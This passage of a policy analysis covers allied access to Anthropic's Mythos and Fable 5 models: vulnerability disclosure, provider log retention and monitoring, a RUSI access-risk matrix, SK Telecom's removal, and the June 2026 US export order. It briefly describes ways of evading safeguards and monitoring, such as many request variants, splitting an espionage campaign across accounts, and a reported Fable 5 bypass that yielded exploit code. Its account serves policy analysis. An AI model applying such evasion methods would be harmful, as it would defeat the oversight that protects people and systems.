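A list of flaws can be more useful to an attacker than the model that found them, because the searching is already done. In June, a US official said Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during a test the government had arranged (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). No outsider had broken in, but the findings would be very valuable to a hostile intelligence service. An ally that scans its own defence networks will produce similar findings.

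Installing a patch makes leaked information about a flaw harmless on that system, but it does not undo earlier attacks. Repairs have been so slow that many of the flaws on any stolen list would probably still be exploitable months later.

The usual safeguard is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maintainer privately and both withhold the details until a patch is ready. This works well for a bug with one maintainer but less well among allies, because the same flaw may affect a Japanese bank, an Australian port and a German ministry, each with a claim to early warning. Every extra recipient can protect itself sooner but may also leak the details. A sensible compromise is to send the technical details only to those who can write the patch, and to tell everyone else which product to isolate or watch. Scanning no faster than engineers can make repairs would also limit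 the number of known, unpatched flaws that could leak.

### The ally's code in the provider's logs

Hosted access also exposes the ally to its supplier. When a grid operator has a model check its control software, the provider's log holds the code and the model's description of the weak points. The operator can patch the flaws, but anyone who has read the log will still know how its systems work.

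Many regulated companies had dealt with this through zero data retention, in which the provider discards each request after answering it. Anthropic ended it for its strongest models on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is the same model as the restricted Mythos 5, with extra safeguards that allow general sale. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps every prompt and answer for 30 days, even when customers use the models through other companies' clouds. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements, and customers could not opt out.

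Anthropic had a good reason. Some attackers try to get past a model's safeguards by sending hundreds of slight variations on one request, hoping one will work. An espionage campaign may spread its work over many sessions and accounts so that each request looks harmless. A provider that deletes each request as soon as it answers it cannot detect either pattern.

By default, the policy bars all Anthropic employees from reading the logs. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a tamper-proof record shows that they did. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

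This is probably tolerable for an ordinary company. Defence users are in a worse position, because an authorised attack on a ministry's own network looks very much like a real one. The system is therefore most likely to flag the conversations that the ministry most wants to keep secret. People may read flagged conversations and the developer may keep them for longer, so a safeguard against misuse by allies can also expose an honest ally's secrets to the developer.

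Customers objected, and in September Anthropic announced a different arrangement, described in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems still examine the traffic, but they send warnings to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. More than 100 customers helped design the arrangement, among them a group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced its own system for monitoring without keeping prompts, according to Willing (2026), *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

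This solves much of the secrecy problem by making the customer responsible for investigating itself. This works when a thief is using an employee's account, since the employer wants to catch the thief. It is useless if the person who receives the warnings is the leaker, or if a government is knowingly breaking the terms. It also takes staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the security team must now handle the alerts, and a small utility may have nobody to do it.

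Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn. Until then, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention for internal work. Anthropic's *Covered Models* does not extend this temporary exemption to the Mythos models, so the allies with the most sensitive work, who use the least restricted model, are still waiting for the system.

### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

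Hurel and colleagues wanted to replace the general idea that more access means more risk with something a developer could use when negotiating with an outside tester. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025, consulted 39 experts, including people from AI companies, and had drafts reviewed in early 2026. Google supported the project. The paper covers independent evaluators of closed models but not government regulators, and it wasn't written for banks or ministries that want to use a model every day.

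It adopts three levels of access. AL1, or black-box access, gives the evaluator only the model's answers. AL2, or grey-box access, adds some information about the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gave to different words, and may let the evaluator retrain it on their own data. AL3, or white-box access, includes the weights and the developer's own test results. Almost all the allied access in this field is AL1. A ministry with its own copy of the weights would have much of AL3.

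The matrix sets eight types of access against eight kinds of harm. A rating is high if the attack would be much harder without that type of access, medium if the access helps noticeably, and low if it contributes only indirectly. Part of the matrix looks like this:

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts its term |
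|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Seeing evaluation results | Not rated | Medium | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Reaching the servers that run it | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

Every type of access carries some risk, since even simple queries allow some distillation. Permission to change the model is the most dangerous, because a user could plant a hidden fault that affects everyone who uses that version afterwards. Stolen credentials and forgotten accounts make nearly every other attack easier. Test results deserve more protection than they usually get, since they show an attacker which safeguards are weak. The row on servers matters to allies that want the model hosted at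 home, because Hurel and colleagues describe access to that infrastructure as the hardest to detect and revoke.

The ratings are expert judgements that the paper calls indicative. "High" describes how much the access helps an attacker, not how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. The matrix also takes the developer's perspective, so it has no column for an ally's code held in the developer's logs, or for a list of flaws in somebody else's software. An ally negotiating terms would need to add both.

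The recommended controls are technical, procedural and contractual. The developer is responsible for the technical controls, which include secure enclaves, hardware login keys and credentials that expire automatically. The developer and the user share responsibility for most procedures, such as reviewing session logs and removing departed staff's access. Contracts should ban the kind of logging that distillation requires, set deadlines for reporting a breach and require the user to pass a security assessment before getting access. The list has no separate entry for manipulation of the model, although that risk gets the highest rating in the matrix wherever users can change the model.

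The advice most relevant to the April breach is to give people only the access their task requires and to end it on time. This is standard cybersecurity practice and requires no new AI research, but it is much harder to carry out across hundreds of organisations and their contractors than to write into an agreement.

### How long can an allied list be?

Suppose that each organisation on a list has a 1% chance of a leak in any year, and that one organisation's luck has no bearing on another's. The chance that a given organisation gets through the year safely is 0.99. For *n* organisations, the chance of at least one leak is

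1 − 0.99ⁿ

This comes to 39% with 50 organisations, about the size of Glasswing in April, and 87% with 200, about its size after the June expansion. To bring the figure for 200 organisations down to 39%, each would have to cut its risk by three quarters. The 1% is only an example, and nobody has published a measured rate.

Both assumptions are wrong. Organisations share contractors, cloud providers and login software, so their leaks are not independent. In the extreme case, if every leak came through one shared supplier with a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one leak would stay at 1% however many organisations were on the list, but a failure would expose all of them at once. The April breach came through a vendor, and counting the approved companies would not have revealed that risk. Attackers also link the members' risks, because a spy who fails at one bank will try the next.

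Some members also carry more risk than others. Suppose 199 careful organisations each have a 0.1% chance of leaking access and one careless organisation has a 20% chance. The chance of at least one leak is about 34%. Removing the careless member lowers it to 18%, while removing a careful one makes almost no difference. In this example, inspecting members reduces the risk far more than capping their number. The number of people with accounts matters too, as Lindner's remark about thousands of users implies. A bank that gives the model to 20 specialists is a smaller risk than one that gives it to 2,000 programmers.

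A shorter list leaves more hospitals and power companies waiting for others to find their flaws, and attackers may find them first. A list of several hundred well-checked organisations seems defensible for hosted access, because the provider can close a leaking account within minutes of noticing the leak. A developer could not take back stolen weights, however. If ten allied governments each had a 1% yearly chance of losing their copy, the chance of at least one theft within five years would be 39%.

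## SK Telecom: an ally's company is removed over alleged ties to China

According to Yoon's *SKT Joins Anthropic's 'Glasswing'*, SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, announced on 4 June 2026 that it had joined Project Glasswing. It lost access to Claude Mythos within about a week. The White House suspected the company of ties to China and had asked Anthropic to remove it, and Anthropic complied at once. The request was not a legal order. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the letter of 12 June in which the US government first required a licence for foreign access. The government has not published its evidence against SK Telecom.

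### The list of 111 and the 50 extra names

Most of what the public knows about the sequence of events comes from the Washington Post, which relied on two anonymous White House officials, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. The administration approved a list of 111 organisations that Anthropic had given it. Anthropic later disclosed that about 50 more had received access. It did not name them for several days, after which officials began to consider export controls, according to Gyu (2026) in *Did the U.S. government's export restrictions on Anthropic's model*. The officials then found a Korean telecommunications company they suspected of links with China. The Post did not name the company, but WIRED later identified it as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*.

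The two groups total about 161, but Anthropic announced about 150 new members on 2 June. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* gives both sets of figures without explaining the difference, which may just be rounding.

Which group SK Telecom was in matters more. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* places the company among the late additions, but Kim (2026), in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*, says only that it was on the list Anthropic provided. The administration had already approved the 111, but if SK Telecom was one of the 50, Anthropic had let in a company the government had not reviewed, despite having said the expansion followed weeks of close collaboration with Washington. SK Telecom's own announcement put its name in the Korean press on 4 June.

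### Did SK Telecom cause the export order?

On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. Officials cited by the Post said the administration had by then been considering export controls for several weeks. A dispute over SK Telecom does not easily explain that timing, because the company had announced its membership only eight days before the ban. Either its access began well before the announcement or the administration already had other reasons to consider controls.

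SK Telecom plays a smaller part in WIRED's account. WIRED reports that the White House did not threaten export controls when it asked for the removal, and that the export-control order came after Amazon reported a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, the version for general sale. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* summarises WIRED as saying that the two incidents together made the White House lose confidence in Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal called the Amazon warning the trigger. Gizmodo notes that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the Post, which gives SK Telecom more weight. His ownership is a reason to treat the Post's version with caution, but it doesn't show that the officials the Post cited were wrong.

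Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, adds a third possible cause, Anthropic's older quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, and thinks the truth may never come out. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, declined to confirm or deny the report about Amazon at a congressional hearing, according to S&P Global.

The SK Telecom case probably helped destroy trust but did not determine what the order covered. Anthropic had already removed the company, so keeping it out did not require a ban on every foreigner.

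### Testing the allegation

SK Telecom earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there, according to Tom's Hardware. China provided about 0.015% of the company's total revenue that year, which was 17.9 trillion won, or roughly $13 billion. SK Telecom's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) shows that the seven were locally hired staff. The count excludes employees of subsidiaries and expatriates, of whom the company had 15 across all its foreign offices. Even if all 15 expatriates had worked in China, the total there would have been 22 out of 5,493 employees.

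The company's history in China is more substantial. In 2004 it formed a joint venture called UNISK with China Unicom, a state-owned carrier. In 2006 it bought $1 billion of China Unicom's convertible bonds, which became a stake of about 6.6%. It sold the stake in 2009 for $1.3 billion. It still reports an investment in UNISK worth about $17 million, and its *Sustainability Report 2025* still lists a holding company in Beijing.

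Other affiliates of SK Group, the conglomerate that controls SK Telecom, have larger interests in China, with extensive business in semiconductors and energy. Tom's Hardware takes these to be the real source of the concern. But SK hynix, the group's chipmaker, has factories in Wuxi and Dalian and received Mythos access in the same expansion, and no published account mentions a request to remove it before the general ban. If the White House was worried about the group's exposure to China, it seems to have acted against SK Telecom even though SK hynix was much more exposed.

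SK Telecom said there was no basis for linking it with China. That is an overstatement, because the company has an office in Beijing and a joint venture with a Chinese state carrier. The other two Korean carriers also denied involvement. LG Uplus, which uses equipment from China's Huawei in its networks, said it had never applied for Mythos.

SK Telecom had also invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023. Its chief executive disclosed a further investment on 10 June 2026, at about the time the company lost access, according to *SKT, 美 앤트로픽 추가 투자* (안, 2026). These investments give SK Telecom a reason to protect Anthropic's technology, but they also give Anthropic a commercial reason to think well of SK Telecom. An outside reviewer would therefore have been useful, and the White House was entitled to look closely.

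All of these are commercial ties. They differ from diversion, which means passing a controlled technology to a user or for a purpose that the supplier has not approved. Evidence of diversion might include a login from Beijing, a password held by another SK company, or many queries about software that SK Telecom does not use. Because Anthropic hosts the model, it could have checked its records for most of these signs. Neither Anthropic nor the government has said publicly that it found any.

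There may have been very little to find. *US export controls on Mythos* (Shin, 2026) reported on 14 June that the Korean members had received credentials but had not yet begun active use. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, estimated a roughly 20% chance that any entity with substantive links to China had obtained meaningful access before the order. That estimate is a judgement based largely on the same press reports, and it allows for the possibility of intelligence that has not been made public.

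SK Telecom's 2025 data breach is a better reason for caution than questions of ownership. The company disclosed in April 2025 that the breach had exposed the SIM data of all 23 million of its users, and the Korean privacy regulator later fined it a record 135 billion won, according to a news report in an exhibit published by the US Trade Representative's office. FutureSearch notes that the attack had suspected links to Chinese state hackers. Such hackers could steal a Mythos password even from a company with no Chinese business. The published accounts of the White House's objection do not mention the breach.

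### Foreign ownership, control or influence

US officials have long judged companies with foreign ties. The main rules concern foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) and apply to American companies that want to handle classified information. A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power, even if unused, to direct the company's decisions in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work.

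Applicants fill in a form about their foreign shareholders, directors, debts, contracts and income. They must declare, for instance, any single foreign source that provides 5% or more of their revenue, and any stake of 10% or more in a foreign business. Officials examine each declared tie and decide whether a protective measure can deal with it, so a declaration does not by itself disqualify an applicant.

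The rules do not cover SK Telecom, which as a Korean company is itself a foreign interest. They become useful if China takes the place of the foreign interest. SK Telecom's Chinese revenue would then be far below the 5% threshold, but it would have to declare UNISK, in which it has held 49%. Officials would go on to weigh seven main factors:

| FOCI factor | SK Telecom, with China as the foreign interest |
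|---|---|
| Espionage against US targets | A long record for China; no public accusation against SK Telecom |
| Unauthorised technology transfer | No public evidence against SK Telecom |
| Sensitivity of what the company would receive | Very high, since Mythos can write working exploits |
| Source and extent of foreign control | No Chinese controlling shareholder identified; UNISK and the group's factories are Korean investments in China |
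| Compliance with US law | No violation reported in this case |
| Security agreements between governments | South Korea is a treaty ally and has had a military information agreement with the United States since 1987 |
| Ownership by a foreign government | No Chinese state holding identified; the UNISK partner is state-owned |

The fourth factor is the difficult one, because the Chinese government can threaten a Korean company's factories in China even though it has no vote in the company's decisions. In 2017, after the Korean conglomerate Lotte provided land for a US missile-defence system, Chinese authorities closed dozens of its supermarkets. They could put similar pressure on SK Group through SK hynix. This is the best argument for looking at the whole group, and it applies more strongly to SK hynix and Samsung, which run the factories themselves.

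### Validated end users: Korean chip factories in China

The validated end-user programme is a closer comparison because SK hynix has been in it. The Commerce Department created the programme in 2007 to let trusted companies in China receive US technology without a separate export licence for each shipment. Each approval names the company, the sites and the goods. A committee from several departments must agree unanimously to admit a company but can remove one by majority vote.

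SK hynix's factory in Wuxi and Samsung's in Xi'an were both members. After the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, the two companies received temporary permission to keep importing it. A year later, Commerce broadened their validated status to cover much of the restricted equipment, with no end date. Commerce allowed sensitive American equipment into China because it trusted the Korean companies that ran it.

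In August 2025 Commerce announced that it would withdraw the status of both companies' factories, along with that of the Dalian plant SK hynix had bought from Intel. It gave 120 days' notice, until 31 December. Commerce called the arrangement a loophole that put American manufacturers at a disadvantage, but did not accuse the companies of diversion. It said it would license what the factories needed to keep running, but not to expand or upgrade. At the end of the year it approved annual licences for 2026.

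Applicants to the programme face six main questions. Here is how SK Telecom would probably fare.

1. **Is the work civilian?** Yes. Protecting a phone network is civilian work, although governments use the network too.
2. **Has the company obeyed US export controls?** The public record of this case contains no violation.
3. **Does it need an inspection before approval?** Yes, because of the 2025 breach.
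4. **Can it meet the conditions?** This is the most doubtful point. SK Telecom says it has since overhauled its security, and an inspector would have to test that.
5. **Will it accept inspections afterwards?** Nobody has reported asking.
6. **What are its relations with other companies, American and foreign?** It would have to explain UNISK, the Beijing office and its dealings with the rest of SK Group, as well as its investment in Anthropic.

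A committee with these answers could reasonably have delayed approval, but it would have had little basis for refusing it permanently. However, officials had good reason to act faster with Mythos than they had with the factories, because an employee can pass on a password or an exploit in seconds, whereas a chipmaking machine weighs many tonnes and an inspector can check that it is still in Wuxi.

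### Remedies short of removal

The need to act quickly justified suspending SK Telecom's access. Anthropic could have disabled the company's credentials within minutes, checked its logs, and given the company and the South Korean government a date for a decision. If Washington had secret intelligence, it could have shared it with Seoul under the 1987 agreement without giving it to the company.

The mildest FOCI measure is a board resolution that formally shuts a foreign shareholder out of classified work. Stronger agreements put security-cleared outsiders on the board, and the strongest require a foreign owner to hand its voting rights to approved US citizens. The strongest agreements would achieve nothing here, because nobody has identified a Chinese owner to exclude. A technology control plan would be more useful, because it sets out who may use the sensitive material, where they may use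 it, and how the company will keep everyone else away from it.

Such a plan could have limited SK Telecom's use of Mythos to a few named security staff in Korea, working on the company's own network from dedicated machines. It could have barred the Beijing office and all other SK companies from the model and its findings. SK Telecom could also have sold its $17 million stake in UNISK, a small holding for a company of its size. Anthropic could have borrowed inspections from the validated end-user programme, along with an approval that lapses unless SK Telecom renews it.

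If Washington still objected, the Korea Internet & Security Agency, a public body that joined Glasswing in the same expansion, could have run the model on SK Telecom's software and given the company only the flaws and their fixes, so that SK Telecom never held a password to the model. This would have been slower, and the agency would have needed enough engineers and the carrier's permission to examine its code. But it would have given some protection to a network that attackers had already broken into once.

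Anthropic itself did not treat SK Telecom as a Chinese front. On 17 June it opened an office in Seoul, signed a memorandum with South Korea's science ministry and named SK Telecom among its local partners.

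## The June 2026 US order that cut off all foreign users

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without an export licence. Commerce made no exception for allies, so a Canadian hospital faced the same ban as a Russian intelligence agency. By the time Anthropic opened its Seoul office on 17 June, no customer in any country could use either model.

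On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing members. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Within hours, the company had switched off both models for all users, including Americans.

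### When access came back

Published accounts disagree about when access returned, partly because they define its return differently. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) first reported that Fable 5 had come back on 18 June with nationality checks, then corrected the report because both models were still offline on 22 June. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 but kept the ban on Fable 5. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

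| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to a small number of Glasswing members | On sale worldwide |
| 12 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 June | Licence requirement ends for listed organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff | Still off |
| 30 June | Licence requirement ends for everyone; a set of US organisations has the model back | Licence requirement ends; still off |
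| 1 July | Anthropic announces that access has returned, with no separate date for foreign members | Back on Anthropic's own services worldwide |

The date when Glasswing's foreign members got Mythos 5 back is less clear. The letter no longer barred them from 30 June, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published that day, named only US organisations as having the model again. It said the company was still coordinating with the government over other members, domestic and international. A one-line update on 1 July announced that access to both models was restored but did not mention the foreign members. Neither Anthropic nor any of those members appears to have published a date since. They were therefore without Mythos 5 for at least 18 days, and some may have waited much longer for clearance, although no published rule required it.

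### Two accounts of the bypass

The dispute began when Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. By his account, a company that both sides trusted had demonstrated the bypass, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and it turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. Sacks described the danger in terms of a working cyber weapon. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that companies besides Amazon had also given warnings.

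Anthropic first said, on 12 June, that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. It said the technique had found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any special technique. On 30 June the company disclosed a slightly more serious finding, that Fable 5 had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them succeeded.

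That comparison is the best evidence on Anthropic's side. It comes from an interested party, but Commerce does not appear to have published any evaluation of its own. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses a larger number of harmless coding requests. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of Commerce, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had supposedly made the order necessary, though strong safeguards can still have one serious flaw.

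### From a statute to a private letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main law under which the Commerce Department controls exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the purpose.

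Exporters usually start by looking an item up on a control list. In January 2025 the Biden administration added an entry for the weights of some AI models, but four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule containing that entry. Commerce therefore had no working list entry for Fable 5.

Commerce instead used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that some kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The Anthropic letter applied to every foreign person in the world. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House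 committee in July that these letters do not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of the letter's terms. Anthropic needed a licence to send the models out of the United States, to move them between or within foreign countries, or to release them to a foreign person inside the United States. US law treats such a release as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The requirement would last until Commerce sent another letter. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* cites a Bloomberg report that Lutnick threatened criminal charges for breaking it.

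Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, and neither fits the order well. One, a section of the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. In a letter of 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked whether Commerce had consulted other departments and given public notice, as the Act requires before Commerce identifies such a technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked who could restore access, and by what criteria.

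The other provision, in the regulations, concerns items that might help military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this provision covers a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, whereas the letter covered foreigners from every country and did not specify the military-intelligence use. If Commerce had kept to those countries, the letter would not have applied to Canadian, Japanese or German users, but Anthropic would still have had to distinguish a Chinese user in New York from a British one.

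### Is an answer from a hosted model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented for the government to control both AI models and the provision of access to them. Access is harder to treat as an export. If Anthropic shipped the weights to London on a disk, it would plainly be exporting the model, but an analyst there who uses Fable 5 through a browser never receives the weights.

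For a foreigner inside the United States, the regulations apply only if there is a "release" of technology or source code, the version of a program that people write and read. Harvard Law Review's essay argues that hosted use is not a release. Commerce explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing about how the technology works. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable 5 user sees none of the model's weights, design or source code.

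In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that the controls had not traditionally covered remote use.

Commerce would probably reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release, and it could point to Anthropic's own complaints about Alibaba. The essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can recover something like the source code from object code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. If sharing object code is not a release even though source code can be laboriously extracted from it, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model a release.

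The comparison is a little weaker now that Mythos Preview can do much of that reconstruction by itself, but a court would have to apply the exclusion as Commerce wrote it. Distillation is also a poor reason to ban the London analyst, who might ask the model 50 questions a day, though it would justify banning known distillers or limiting how much one customer can ask.

Commerce has a much stronger claim over the weights. Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights probably receive controlled technology, if the model is controlled. But a control confined to the weights would barely affect ordinary customers, and Rozenshtein warns that it could shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. The June letter covered Anthropic's foreign staff for two weeks before Lutnick exempted them.

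#### Controlling the answers instead

Under a different theory, each answer is the export, which avoids the problem of release because the user certainly receives the answer. The regulations define technology as information necessary for, among other things, developing or using a controlled item. Some equipment and software for cyberattacks is controlled, so an answer that explains how to build it might be controlled too.

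Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes the general case for this theory. It reports that the Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading US developers by asking straightforward questions about several categories of weapons and military equipment, without trying to get past safeguards. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably fall under US arms-export rules. The testers did not build anything to check that the information was correct, so the tests show only that models can produce the kind of material the rules control.

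On this theory the developer is the exporter, because it decides who can use the model. It could be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering. An answer that needs no licence for a Canadian in Canada might be illegal to give to a Russian in Russia. The developer would therefore also have to know what each answer contained and who was reading it, which no developer can reliably do at present.

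The theory does not justify the June letter, which named the models but identified no controlled item that their answers might help to make. Most answers, such as a translation or a spreadsheet formula, have nothing to do with weapons or cyberattacks. To justify a total ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too unreliable to separate dangerous answers from the rest, and that was the point in dispute. Controls on answers would restrict allies less than a ban on the model. Allied defence ministries that need working exploits to test their own networks would be the most likely to suffer.

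The government might also be able to use the Treasury's sanctions law, because sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But that law protects "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, and it has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

#### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, lost the model along with everybody else. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington, asking the judge to set the order aside, and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that a model's answers are protected informational material and that the government had gone beyond the 2018 Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

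Legion dropped the case after the models returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The court therefore did not rule on whether hosted use is an export. Commerce would probably win a case about model weights but could well lose one about ordinary hosted use, although American courts are often reluctant to overrule the executive on national security. An ally could be without a model for months while it waited for a ruling.

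### Four users under the letter

Under the regulations, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The table shows how the two letters apply, assuming in Commerce's favour that giving someone hosted access to the model counts as exporting or releasing it.

| User | Did Anthropic need a licence from 12 June? | And for Mythos 5 from 26 June? |
|---|---|---|
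| British analyst in London | Yes, as an export to a foreign person abroad | Yes, unless a listed organisation employed the analyst |
| German on a work visa in New York | Yes, as a deemed export to Germany | Yes, unless a listed organisation employed the German |
| US permanent resident living in the United States | No | No |
| US citizen abroad | Probably, because the export leaves the country | Probably, unless the citizen worked for a listed organisation |

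It is unclear whether the order also covered Americans abroad. Anthropic's public summary mentioned only foreign nationals, which would leave an American in Paris free to use Fable 5. But Mayer Brown reads the letter as covering any export of the models, including exports to foreign persons, and sending a controlled item out of the United States is normally an export whoever receives it. On that reading, Anthropic needed a licence for both the American in Paris and the British analyst if using a hosted model counts as an export, and for neither if it doesn't.

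The second letter made access depend more on a person's employer than on their nationality. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter exempted the organisations in an annex "and their foreign national employees", and that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. On that wording, a British analyst in the London office of an American company in the annex could use Mythos 5, while someone in the same job at a British bank could not.

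### Why everybody lost access

In practice all four users lost both models on 12 June. A developer can see a customer's email address, payment details and approximate location, but none of these proves nationality. They don't distinguish the German in New York from an American living there. Many business customers also build the model into their own products, as Legion did, and Anthropic may know nothing about the people who use those products.

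Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut everyone out. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, the order took effect at once, and a mistake could be a crime. With more notice, Anthropic might have handled Mythos 5 differently, since a few vetted organisations could have listed which of their security staff were foreign. Many of those organisations would then have lost part of the team that used the model.

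The shutdown gave Americans a reason to oppose the order. The one customer known to have sued was American, and Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the US AI industry. Allies may not have this protection next time. Anthropic already checks the photo ID of individuals who apply to its cyber programme. If developers start to check passports more widely, a future order could cut off foreign users without affecting Americans.

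### What allied defenders lost

Allied defenders probably lost less than the headlines implied. The order covered two models that were three days old, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reported that some Glasswing members could still use the older Mythos Preview, although it is unclear how many of them were foreign. Members that kept Preview lost only the newer version's improvements over it. South Korean members had not yet begun active use.

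Losing Fable 5 mattered even less for cyber defence, because its safeguards blocked most security work and passed the requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, which stayed online. Axios's claim that the order had "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities seems too strong unless foreign members also lost Preview. Nobody has published a count of flaws that went unrepaired because of the order.

The order did greater damage to planning. Foreign organisations had joined Glasswing only ten days earlier, and Anthropic was looking to let in more businesses at the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). A power company that wants to scan its control software has to assign engineers, book downtime and train staff, and it will hesitate to do that for a tool it may suddenly lose.

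Canada is in the Five Eyes and was reportedly among the countries in the June expansion, but it lost access along with all other foreign users. Britain asked for an exemption, while Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke about dependence. Bloomberg Government's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) quotes him as saying on 14 June that nobody had done anything wrong, but "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this". In his view, Canada needed to build more of its own AI and diversify.

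Canada would gain little by diversifying only among American suppliers. Buying from OpenAI and Google as well would make it safer against one company's bankruptcy or bad decisions, but Commerce could send either of them the same letter. To be safe from that, Canada needs models it can run itself, though the best open-weight ones are some months behind. A sensible plan would be to keep such a model ready for essential work and use the American one whenever it is available.

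In an open letter, over 80 security executives and specialists, some of them from Nvidia and Adobe, urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions. They agreed with Anthropic that the government had overstated the threat. The signatories know the field, but some had a stake in the outcome. Nvidia, for example, was one of Glasswing's founding partners.

### The security case for the order

Officials still had a respectable case for acting quickly. Only safeguards separate Fable 5, which anyone can buy, from a model that Anthropic says finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic also concedes that somebody will probably eventually find a universal bypass, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks. If officials believed that a bypass was close and that Anthropic had refused to act, a short pause that Commerce could reverse within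 weeks made sense, because nobody can take back an exploit once it has spread.

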